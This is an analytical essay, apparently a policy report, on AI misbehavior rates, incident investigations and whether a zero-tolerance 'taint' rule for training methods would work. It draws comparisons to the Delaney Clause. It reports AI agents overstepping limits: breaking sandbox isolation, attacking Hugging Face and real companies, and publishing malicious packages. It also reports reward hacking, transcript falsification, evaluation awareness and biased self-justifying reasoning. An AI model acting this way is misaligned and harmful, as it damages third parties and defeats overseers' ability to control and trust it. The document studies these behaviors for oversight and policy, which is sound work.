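The harness, the program that connects a model to its tools and runs it as an agent, can matter just as much. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of cases on average with its developer's harness and in 97% with a general-purpose one. The average changed much less for the other five models in this comparison, and GPT-6 Astra's fell slightly.

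Skill also affects the rates. On matched tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found the planted clues less often than three newer models, so they had fewer chances to cheat. They also cheated less often when they found one. A rising rate from one generation to the next can therefore reflect a greater ability to find shortcuts, a greater willingness to take them, or both.

### How often models recognize a test

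Evaluation awareness can also lower the misbehavior rates measured in tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labeled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as evaluations, mostly because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It labeled between 98.9% and 100% of conventional tests as evaluations, and its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It labeled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, about the same rate as for real ones.

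A model that can recognize a test when asked doesn't necessarily consider whether it is being tested while working, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for mentions of being evaluated. They found mentions in 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Most of those in the scheming tests came from a single test, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where 44% of runs included one. Eight of the fifteen scheming tests had none. Reasoning about oversight more generally, such as how someone would grade the work, was far more common, appearing in 62% of runs on the scheming tests and 76% on tests for reward hacking, compared with 0.12% in real use.

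The earlier experiment on o3 suggested that this awareness reduces covert actions. In *CheatBench*, however, agents cheated in 74.6% of the runs in which they suspected a test of their honesty and in 62.3% of the others. Many agents therefore cheat even when they suspect that someone is watching for it. The higher rate doesn't show that suspicion makes agents cheat, because an agent must find the planted clue before it can either follow it or remark that it looks like bait. This alone would make cheating and suspicion occur together.

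A low misbehavior rate on a conventional test is harder for an inspector to interpret than a high one, because an agent that suspects it is being tested might behave well only for that reason. An agent that cheats even when it suspects a test is unlikely to be more honest when it thinks it is unobserved. Replaying real conversations largely avoids the problem, but the best version requires the developer's private data.

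### From a model's rate to its training method

GPT-5.4's rate of cheating on AISI's tasks is about 400 times its rate of calculator hacking in ChatGPT. Much of this difference probably arises because the rates have different denominators. Most ChatGPT requests offer no opportunity to cheat, but the replies to them still count toward the total, whereas test designers choose tasks on which cheating is possible and often tempting. If one ChatGPT conversation in a hundred offered an opportunity and the model cheated in 14% of those, its rate in real use would be only 0.14%.

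Misbehavior rates from real use are better for estimating how often ordinary users encounter a fault, while tests are better for finding out what a model will do when it has a reason and a chance to misbehave. Tests can also reveal acts too rare to appear in a sample of conversations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, though many everyday users of the tested models may never have noticed any.

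Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that minor cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. The training experiments only partly support this, because Hacker-Opus went on to carry out simulated attacks but the models in the June 2026 experiment did not. A high score on either benchmark is a good reason to investigate a model for severe misbehavior, but weak evidence that the model would engage in it.

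Even a reliable misbehavior rate describes a model, not the training method to which a taint designation applies. Gray Swan measured a rate of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google may have screened its training tasks better, changed its rewards or added safety training, or the models' sizes may explain the difference. Outsiders can't tell because the training recipes are private.

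Some large differences have nothing to do with training. One added sentence cut GPT-6 Astra's score by more than 90%, and a different harness more than doubled Muse Spark 1.3's, without any change to either model's weights. An agreement that set a limit on misbehavior would have to specify the tasks, the instructions, the harness and what counts as a violation. Otherwise, a developer could keep using the same training method and bring a model under the limit by changing its instructions.

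## Incident reports: severe acts and the search for their cause in training

Severe acts are rare in ordinary conversations, so outsiders learn about them mainly from incident reports. The usefulness of these reports under a taint clause would depend on whether the acts differ clearly from everyday misbehavior and whether investigators can trace them to a training method.

### The GPT-4o update

One early case involved only sycophancy, but OpenAI publicly discussed the training behind it. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI edited the system prompt on April 27 to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day.

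The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

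OpenAI called this an "early assessment." It based the assessment on what it knew about each change in the update, and did not report retraining the model with one change removed at a time. The restored version gave more balanced answers, which is good evidence that something in the update caused the flattery but doesn't show which part.

Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator pointed to the system prompt instead. He claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt to reduce the flattery, so the two versions could have differed even if the original prompt didn't cause it.

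OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests tracked sycophancy, though some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's account gives no rate of sycophancy for either version, so it is hard to tell how far the update departed from the baseline rate.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability. The agents should have been isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and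 datasets. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, OpenAI reported in its technical account.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that was running without its usual cybersecurity filters.

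The instructions told the agents to use only the specified vulnerability and said that any other approach would fail. An early report in Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents may not have considered their work cheating. METR later found that the agents often recognized in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One agent acknowledged this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

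The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. They could have passed by submitting those answers, because OpenAI had not set up a grader that read transcripts. But they believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way, so they looked for information about it at Hugging Face. METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% mainly wanted to understand or reach the grader, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts.

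The agents aimed most of their concealment at this nonexistent check. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% falsified parts of them in small tests. METR found only rare and weak evidence of attempts to deceive humans. The clearest examples were the harmless-sounding descriptions agents gave to malicious files they submitted to Hugging Face. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person to what was happening, but none did.

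### Four Claude incidents and the UK test

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, involving four Claude models and seven test runs. All took place in cybersecurity exercises from the same outside company, in which the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's systems. The instructions did not say which systems were off limits. They said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions.

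| Model | What it did | How it described the target | How the episode ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Mostly as a simulation | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated third party's system | As part of a replica of the internet | It recognized a real company and stopped |
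| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target; in the most aggressive run, downloaded user data and deleted an account | As real, but part of the exercise | It lost access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of a third party's machine and read one person's information | As part of the exercise | It used up its budget |

The models appeared to be trying to finish the exercise. Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. The early Opus 4.6 model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to quit eight times, but the quit command did not work.

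Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, because the model kept calling the internet simulated despite strong evidence that it was real. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the results of its actions one at a time, they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

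The researchers then replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the target was real. In 88% of replays, up from about 11%, the model acknowledged that the target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. When the researchers instead added an explicit line that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it.

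These findings changed Anthropic's view. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models' reasoning included claims that the targets were simulated. By September, it considered the behavior misaligned.

In July 2026, the UK institute AISI tested Mythos 5 with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Of these incidents, this one involved the clearest attempt to deceive a person. Anthropic left it out of the September assessment and said it would assess the incident separately.

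### How far these acts stand apart

Breaking into a real company's systems is worse than flattering a user or hardcoding a test, and it seems to be much rarer. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from testing and training and found no other incident as severe as its four. These figures don't give a useful rate, though, because most of those runs offered no chance to attack anyone. An initial scan found possible signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of them.

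The agents' goals are much less distinctive than their acts. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, like a model that hardcodes the answers, and OpenAI classifies their behavior as reward hacking. Anthropic also considers its incidents more severe cases of faults it had already seen, rather than a new kind of misalignment.

Anthropic also built simulations to see how often other models would do similar things. The first was a cybersecurity exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. It tested for the acts seen in Anthropic's own incidents and in the UK test, such as publishing malicious packages and deceiving code reviewers. The second gave models ordinary technical work that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of a sandbox. The third was a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. The table shows some of the results.

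| Model | Severely harmful act in the exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 variant trained to reward hack | Not reported | Not reported | 38% |

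The first column suggests that even severe acts have a background rate when a test pushes models hard enough. All eight production models that Anthropic tested committed severe acts, at rates between 12% and 39% for every model except Mythos 5. These figures probably overstate the danger, because the test used another AI model to provoke bad behavior. In the runs with severe acts, the models also correctly described the situation as fake in some way.

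Only the simulated Hugging Face attack separated the deliberately trained variant, apparently Hacker-Opus, from all the production models. But a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the real attack, so this kind of act isn't confined to experimental models.

### The search for a cause in Mythos 5

Anthropic tried to find out where the biased reasoning came from. It first tested models from several generations in 12 simulated scenarios and scored their reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the most biased. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged less than 2. Several older models scored worse than Mythos 5 but committed far fewer severe acts in the simulated exercise, so biased reasoning alone doesn't explain why Mythos 5 was so much more harmful there.

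The researchers next looked for milder forms of the behavior during reinforcement learning. In the most common form, a model broke a rule, reasoning that the tests wouldn't check for it. An automated classifier flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% near the end. If training had consistently rewarded this reasoning, the rate would probably have risen.

A more specific possible cause was training on simulated websites. Some of these tasks had no working solution, and Mythos 5 sometimes guessed passwords or invented data, then justified it by saying the site wasn't real. This might have taught the model to assume unfamiliar systems are simulated. But such episodes made up only about 0.025% of its reinforcement learning, and they too became less common as training went on.

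The most informative evidence concerned a safeguard that Anthropic had left out. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a few environments designed to teach appropriate limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only if it accepted failure. The other was trained without these environments and with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic's alignment tests showed only a small difference between the two, and employees found the second version much more usable, so the company chose it.

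Anthropic now considers removing those environments a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and continued training with a broader set of them. The average bias score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 in the finished Mythos 5. This is fairly good evidence that the added training reduces biased reasoning, but it doesn't show what caused the bias. It also doesn't isolate the effect of removing the environments, since the experiment used a broader set than the one Anthropic had removed.

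Anthropic found no single root cause. If the lack of safeguard training contributed, a taint designation would have to cover reinforcement learning done without it, a much less precise target than a faulty reward or dataset.

### The case for reward hacking

OpenAI found a closer match between training and the later incident. Its review of past training runs showed that cheating had increased over the runs that contributed to the Hugging Face attack. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it, and was rewarded for the result.

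During one of these runs, the internal model also tried increasingly often to probe systems outside its task. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. Agents had been leaving messages for one another in training since May, after one could not find a file it needed. By July, then, training had already rewarded smaller versions of much of what the agents did at Hugging Face.

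This fits the experiments in which models trained to cheat went on to attack simulated systems. Anthropic also suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in how often they try to leave a sandbox. But the models in the June 2026 experiment learned to cheat without becoming more dangerous, and Mythos 5 never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, even though it was involved in real incidents. Reward hacking therefore likely contributed to the Hugging Face attack. It is also a plausible cause of what Mythos 5 did, but the evidence for that is weaker.

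The test itself also contributed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's evaluations. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join in. In preliminary experiments, running the models with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products reduced attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold, with no change in training.

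### What investigators could not check

None of these investigations included a full control run. OpenAI's review shows that cheating and probing increased during training, but the models also became more capable, which could have made them better at finding shortcuts. Anthropic's experiment with added environments came closest to one, but it tested a remedy and measured biased reasoning rather than attacks on real systems.

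A second OpenAI incident shows how hard it is to separate possible causes. On July 19, agents from a different internal model gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems. That model had different later-stage training, so the cause might lie in something the two models shared. But the agents also found code and keys that earlier agents had left behind, which made the intrusion much easier.

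There are also too few incidents to compare training methods. The four Anthropic incidents involved models trained months apart on different mixes of tasks, and most happened only once. An incident's outcome could also have been different by chance. Anthropic's internal research model stopped when it recognized a real company, but in replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

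The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly developers search, so a developer that searches less thoroughly may have fewer to report. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Meta has disclosed a similar case.

Outside investigators depend heavily on the developer. METR's team, which included Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. The company shared about 1,300 transcripts and answered questions readily, and METR reported that no unexplained redactions affected its main conclusions. But OpenAI set the dates the team could cover, and the investigation was limited to seven questions agreed on by both sides. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the team's report. The team had far too much material to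 read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyze much of it. METR could not rule out that the model had misled the team.

METR's investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training, and OpenAI redacted some information about how it had trained the internal model. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations that would try to trace misbehavior to particular reinforcement learning runs, and acknowledges that these could take weeks or months. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wide-ranging access for an initial eight weeks to investigate its own four incidents. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack would need OpenAI's cooperation even to question the main model, because the company deactivated it after the incident and restricted access to its weights.

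## What a zero-tolerance rule would cover, and the case for and against it

Investigators have so far struggled to trace severe acts to particular features of training. Under a zero-tolerance rule, they would not need to, because one confirmed instance of misbehavior would be enough to halt the method that produced the model. But almost any model will misbehave at least once if someone checks enough of its replies.

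### How soon an ordinary method would fail

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its replies, and each reply is independent of the others. The chance that a single reply is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n replies are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

In ordinary ChatGPT use, GPT-5.4 lied about its tools in 206.8 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, an inspector who checks about 1,450 replies has a 95% chance of finding at least one lie. Even if a better training method made such lies a hundred times rarer, an inspector would have the same chance of finding one in about 145,000 replies, which a popular chatbot writes within minutes.

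Even a model that never misbehaves could fail because of grader mistakes. If an automated grader wrongly flags one clean reply in a thousand, such a model will get about ten false alarms in 10,000 replies, and its chance of getting none is about 1 in 22,000. The table shows the chance of at least one fault or false alarm.

| Replies checked | Model with GPT-5.4's rate | Model 100 times better | Faultless model, grader with 0.1% false alarms |
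|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 2% | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 19% | Over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

Because the rule requires a confirmed instance, reviewers would check each alarm and reject most of the false ones. But if they upheld one false alarm in ten, the faultless model would still have a 63% chance of failing within 10,000 replies.

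Finding the first fault could take more replies than the formula gives, because real faults tend to cluster. One confusing tool, for example, can cause several lies in the same conversation. An inspector who picks tasks likely to elicit faults would need far fewer replies. GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time on the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tasks, so over 20 tasks there is a 95% chance that it cheats at least once. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison, at 0.8% of runs. At that rate, a 95% chance would take about 370 runs.

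The verdict therefore depends heavily on how much an inspector tests and which tasks they use. The two Claude models that cheated only on the harder versions of Thaman's tasks could have passed or failed a zero-tolerance rule, depending on which version the inspector used.

### What a failed test is worth as evidence

An inspector would also learn very little from a failed test about how dangerous a method is. Suppose, for illustration, that developers use 1,000 training methods and 100 of them are dangerous, meaning their models are likely to do serious harm. Before any testing, a given method has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The table compares two signs that could trigger a taint designation.

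| Sign | Acceptable methods that show it | Dangerous methods that show it | Chance that a method showing it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any misbehavior | 882 of 900 (98%) | 100 of 100 (100%) | 100/982 = 10.2% |
| A rarer, more specific sign | 45 of 900 (5%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60/105 = 57% |

Seeing some misbehavior raises the estimated probability that a method is dangerous only from 10% to 10.2%, because acceptable methods produce misbehavior almost as often as dangerous ones. The rarer sign raises the estimate from 10% to 57%.

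However, the rarer sign misses 40 of the dangerous methods. The broader sign would catch those 40 but would also halt 837 more acceptable methods, or about 21 for each additional dangerous one caught. If these are the only two choices, anyone who thinks missing a dangerous method is more than 21 times as bad as needlessly halting an acceptable one should prefer the broad rule. That view isn't absurd if the harm could be catastrophic. But the broad rule halts 982 of the 1,000 methods, so the testing achieves almost nothing. Governments could skip it and halt all 1,000, which would block only 18 more acceptable methods.

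These numbers are based on the assumption that every dangerous method shows some misbehavior. Suppose instead that 10 of the 100 dangerous methods produce models that recognize tests and behave well during them, like method D in the opening example. Then 28 methods would pass, including those 10. A method that passed would be more likely to be dangerous (36%) than one that failed (9%).

### The Delaney Clause

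US food law has had a zero-tolerance rule since 1958, when Congress adopted a clause named after Representative James Delaney. The clause says that no food additive "shall be deemed to be safe if it is found to induce cancer" in people or animals. According to *Les v. Reilly*, a 1992 decision by the federal Ninth Circuit appeals court, scientists had told Congress that nobody could determine a safe dose of a carcinogen. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had also recently approved a carcinogenic pesticide, Aramite, in small quantities. Delaney wanted to rule out such approvals completely.

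The clause came to cover more substances as detection improved. Merrill (1988), in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*, explains that better chemistry found more compounds in food, while more sensitive animal tests identified more of them as carcinogens. Some had been in use for decades. Manufacturers had sold saccharin since the early 1900s, but researchers didn't find that it caused cancer in animals until the early 1970s. Merrill, who had been the FDA's chief counsel in the 1970s, thought these developments gave officials strong reasons to reinterpret the clause or ignore it.

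In a later court case, a trade association for cosmetics makers said that four human carcinogens were known in 1958. By 1978, there were 37, along with more than 500 substances known to cause cancer in animals. The numbers rose because scientists had tested more substances, and tested them better, not because food had become that much more dangerous. In the same way, an inspector who checks more of a model's replies will tend to find more bad ones.

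In 1962, Congress created an exemption that let farmers give livestock carcinogenic drugs if approved methods found no residue in the meat. A 1995 Justice Department opinion, available on the Medical and Public Health Law Site, concluded that the FDA could not treat meat as free of residue once an approved method had detected some, even if the risk was insignificant.

In 1986, the FDA tried to make an exception for very small risks. It approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both caused cancer in laboratory animals. Government scientists had estimated users' lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red one. The consumer group Public Citizen sued under a nearly identical clause that Congress had passed for color additives in 1960. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit ruled, "with some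 reluctance," that the clause allowed no such exception.

The judges also pointed out that an absolute rule can make people less safe. A manufacturer barred from using a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk might switch to one with a one-in-10-million risk of some other toxic harm, since Congress had set a more flexible standard for hazards other than cancer. The judges also gave some reasons why Congress might still have wanted the rule. The public was deeply worried about cancer, and legislators thought people could easily do without a few colors and expected to change the law if the science changed.

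The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a similar attempt with pesticides. It had found that benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin caused cancer, but still allowed residues in processed food because it considered the risk negligible. The Ninth Circuit overturned this in 1992 and said any change to the law would have to come from Congress. EPA officials then warned that they might have to ban at least 32 pesticides, and the agency's former head said farmers might replace some of them with more harmful ones (Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*).

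In 1996, Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and instead required a reasonable certainty that they cause no harm.

The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025, the FDA revoked its approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food and swallowed drugs because it had caused cancer in male rats. The agency said the hormonal mechanism behind the rats' tumors does not occur in humans, but it could not consider this under the clause. Even with an absolute rule, the food ban came 35 years after the agency banned the dye from cosmetics in 1990.

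### Where the comparison fails

The Delaney Clause is less strict than a zero-tolerance taint rule in that one rat with a tumor is not enough to show that an additive induces cancer. Some rats develop tumors anyway, so toxicologists, as Merrill notes, compare how often tumors occur in animals given the substance and in a control group. The size of the risk becomes irrelevant under the clause only after this comparison shows an increase. A rule that halted a training method after one deceptive reply would be like banning an additive because one rat that ate it developed a tumor.

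A faithful copy of the Delaney Clause would therefore require a control run before any method is declared tainted. The checkpoint experiments suggest that many methods would pass this test for sycophancy and reward hacking, since preference training sometimes lowers their rates.

The clause also worked in a market where most products could comply. When it passed, few additives were known carcinogens, and a food company that lost one color could usually buy another. But an AI developer whose training method fails has no method proven to be faultless, so it would have to stop or switch to another that would also fail under enough testing. Additives are also easier to identify than training methods, because each has a fixed chemical structure.

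In other ways the comparison favors a strict rule. Legislators in 1958 chose an absolute ban partly because nobody could calculate a safe dose, and nobody can now say what rate of deception in a training method is safe. If anything, the uncertainty about AI is greater, because the FDA could eventually estimate the risk from Orange No. 17 through animal experiments. No similar method exists for estimating the chance that a model that lies about invoices will someday do something catastrophic. AI could also do much more harm than any food dye. The history of the clause is therefore better evidence about how a zero-tolerance rule works over time than about whether adopting one is wrong.

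### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill in the US Congress comes close to a zero-tolerance rule for AI. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass.

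The bill also covers systems short of superintelligence that have what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics." These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Del Schlangen, in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, counts six such traits in the bill's text, the first being the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. It would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any one of the six.

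The bill targets systems rather than training methods, but it would treat deception at least as broadly as a zero-tolerance taint rule, because the bill, as reported, requires only the capacity to deceive, while a taint rule would require an instance of deception. A single lie would demonstrate that capacity, and arguably so would convincingly playing a liar in a story the user requested.

Schlangen objects that AI systems already in use have the banned traits. He cites the sponsors' own press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. In it, they say that current models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities correspond to traits on the bill's list. Schlangen concedes that people could argue about whether today's models "greatly" accelerate research,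 but the bill doesn't apply that qualifier to automating research. He also objects that criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

The objection is hard to answer if the listed traits are read literally. It is less damaging if the sponsors want to stop today's leading systems from advancing, as the pause suggests. But Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Any general-purpose model that can help with medical research can also write a convincing falsehood, so it would be difficult to ban the capacity to deceive without also banning the model.

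The sponsors may intend a softer remedy for some systems. In their summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and they mention destruction only for superintelligence. But current techniques may not be able to remove deception, since OpenAI's training against covert actions reduced them without eliminating them.

A small change in a definition's wording can also determine whether it covers current models. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defined superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of domains or tasks. The September 23 press release defines it as AI that exceeds those abilities across most domains. Today's best models arguably meet the first definition, but it is less clear that they meet the second.

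The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, uses "precursors" in a different sense, to mean resources and inputs that someone could use to develop superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The government would monitor and restrict these inputs, and an inspector can count chips without judging whether a model has lied.

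### Broad coverage as the aim

Some people would accept a rule that halts nearly every training method because they think that should happen anyway. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes the most detailed case for this. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its researchers treat reward hacking and lying by current models, which persist despite developers' best efforts, as evidence against the whole approach to building AI. They argue that if developers cannot fix these comparatively easy problems, they are unlikely to control a system much more capable than people, when a failure could be irreversible.

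If they are right, the earlier calculation started from the wrong number. Someone who thinks 90% of training methods are dangerous would raise that estimate only to 90.2% after seeing some misbehavior. The test would still be uninformative, but halting the method would probably be correct. MIRI's argument doesn't require an estimate that high. Its researchers consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller risks.

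MIRI's draft agreement limits the computation used in training, whether or not any model has misbehaved. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a basic step of arithmetic.

| Training run | What the draft agreement would require |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Nothing |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

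Post-training means the stages after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The main limit would rule out new training runs on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, but people could keep using existing models. To enforce the limits, governments would move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities (MIRI's *Summary*).

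Limiting computation alone would not be enough, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same amount. The draft therefore also restricts research that would greatly increase capabilities or reduce the computation needed. *Article VIII*, a related treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It, goes further by restricting any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models that would make the models more capable or AI development more efficient. Like a taint clause, it regulates training methods directly, but an official could apply it without finding any misbehavior.

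Under MIRI's proposed agreement, inspectors could examine checkpoints during a monitored run and pause it if they found alarming misbehavior. They would judge each run individually, in addition to enforcing limits that apply to everyone, so the agreement would still restrain a method whose models hid their faults perfectly.

The approach has major drawbacks, some of which MIRI acknowledges. It could last for decades, sacrifice beneficial uses of AI and the US lead in the technology, and expose secrets to inspectors. MIRI also admits that nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model. Its limits are deliberately cautious guesses, and they would halt safe methods along with dangerous ones.

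### Promises made before the evidence

Some advocates of a pause have proposed retroactive if-then commitments, based on what a cautious developer would have promised in 2020. Such a developer might well have promised to pause if an AI system appeared to deceive people, act on misaligned goals or pretend to be aligned. Models have since done all of these things, or come close enough for experts to argue about it. On this view, developers should act as though they had made the promise, and pause until safety researchers agree on what precautions are needed and the developers have put them in place. Ambiguous evidence would not excuse a developer from pausing, because the promise is meant to apply when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for proof.

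This argument has some force against baselines in general. If alarming behavior appears gradually, people may get used to each step and loosen their limits. Commercial pressure makes this more likely, since the developers who would have to stop also decide whether the behavior still seems alarming.

Still, people can have good reasons for changing a limit. Someone writing such a promise in 2020 would probably have imagined an AI that deceived people to pursue its own ends. Much of the deception since then has been cruder, such as a model claiming to have searched the web when it had only used a calculator. It is reasonable to rely less on a warning sign after learning that it is common and usually has a mundane cause, but not merely because people have gotten used to it. The break-in at Hugging Face would be much harder to explain away to that person in 2020, so a retroactive commitment makes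 a better case for acting on severe incidents than for zero tolerance of all misbehavior.

Developers have also made promises of this kind. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement of the superintelligence bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes past commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if safeguards fell behind. The bill's sponsors complain that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to honor these commitments. Whether or not that is fair, such promises usually leave the developer to judge whether its own safeguards are adequate, and a developer that wants to continue has an obvious interest in concluding that they are.

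### Bright lines and common faults

A zero-tolerance rule leaves less to argue about. Under a limit of three times the normal rate, a developer can dispute what is normal, how to count misbehavior, and whether 3.1 times is different from 2.9. Under a zero-tolerance rule, it can dispute only whether the misbehavior happened and whether the rule covers it. An inspector under political pressure can also simply answer that the agreement does not allow exceptions.

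The Delaney Clause offers some support for this. Two federal agencies and several industries tried to soften it, and courts stopped both attempts. Pesticide residues stayed under the strict standard from 1958 until 1996, when Congress openly changed the law. If the law had required officials to weigh risks, they would probably have approved the dyes and pesticides without much public debate.

An international agreement would probably not have courts like these. In MIRI's draft, an Executive Council acts by unanimous consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either country could presumably block a finding against itself. If both were using methods that violated the rule, both would have an interest in interpreting "confirmed" so narrowly that nothing qualified.

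Another argument for zero tolerance is that a fault is no less serious because everyone has it. An inspector who found bad brakes on every bus in a city would not approve the fleet on the grounds that bad brakes were normal. But comparing each training method with ordinary ones could mean accepting whatever level of deception the industry had reached when the agreement took effect.

This is a good reason not to accept the baseline, but it doesn't show that designating methods as tainted one at a time is the right response. If every bus in a city has bad brakes, finding the fault bus by bus would mostly determine which buses are taken out of service first. The city needs to set a brake standard and a deadline for repairs, or take the whole fleet off the road.

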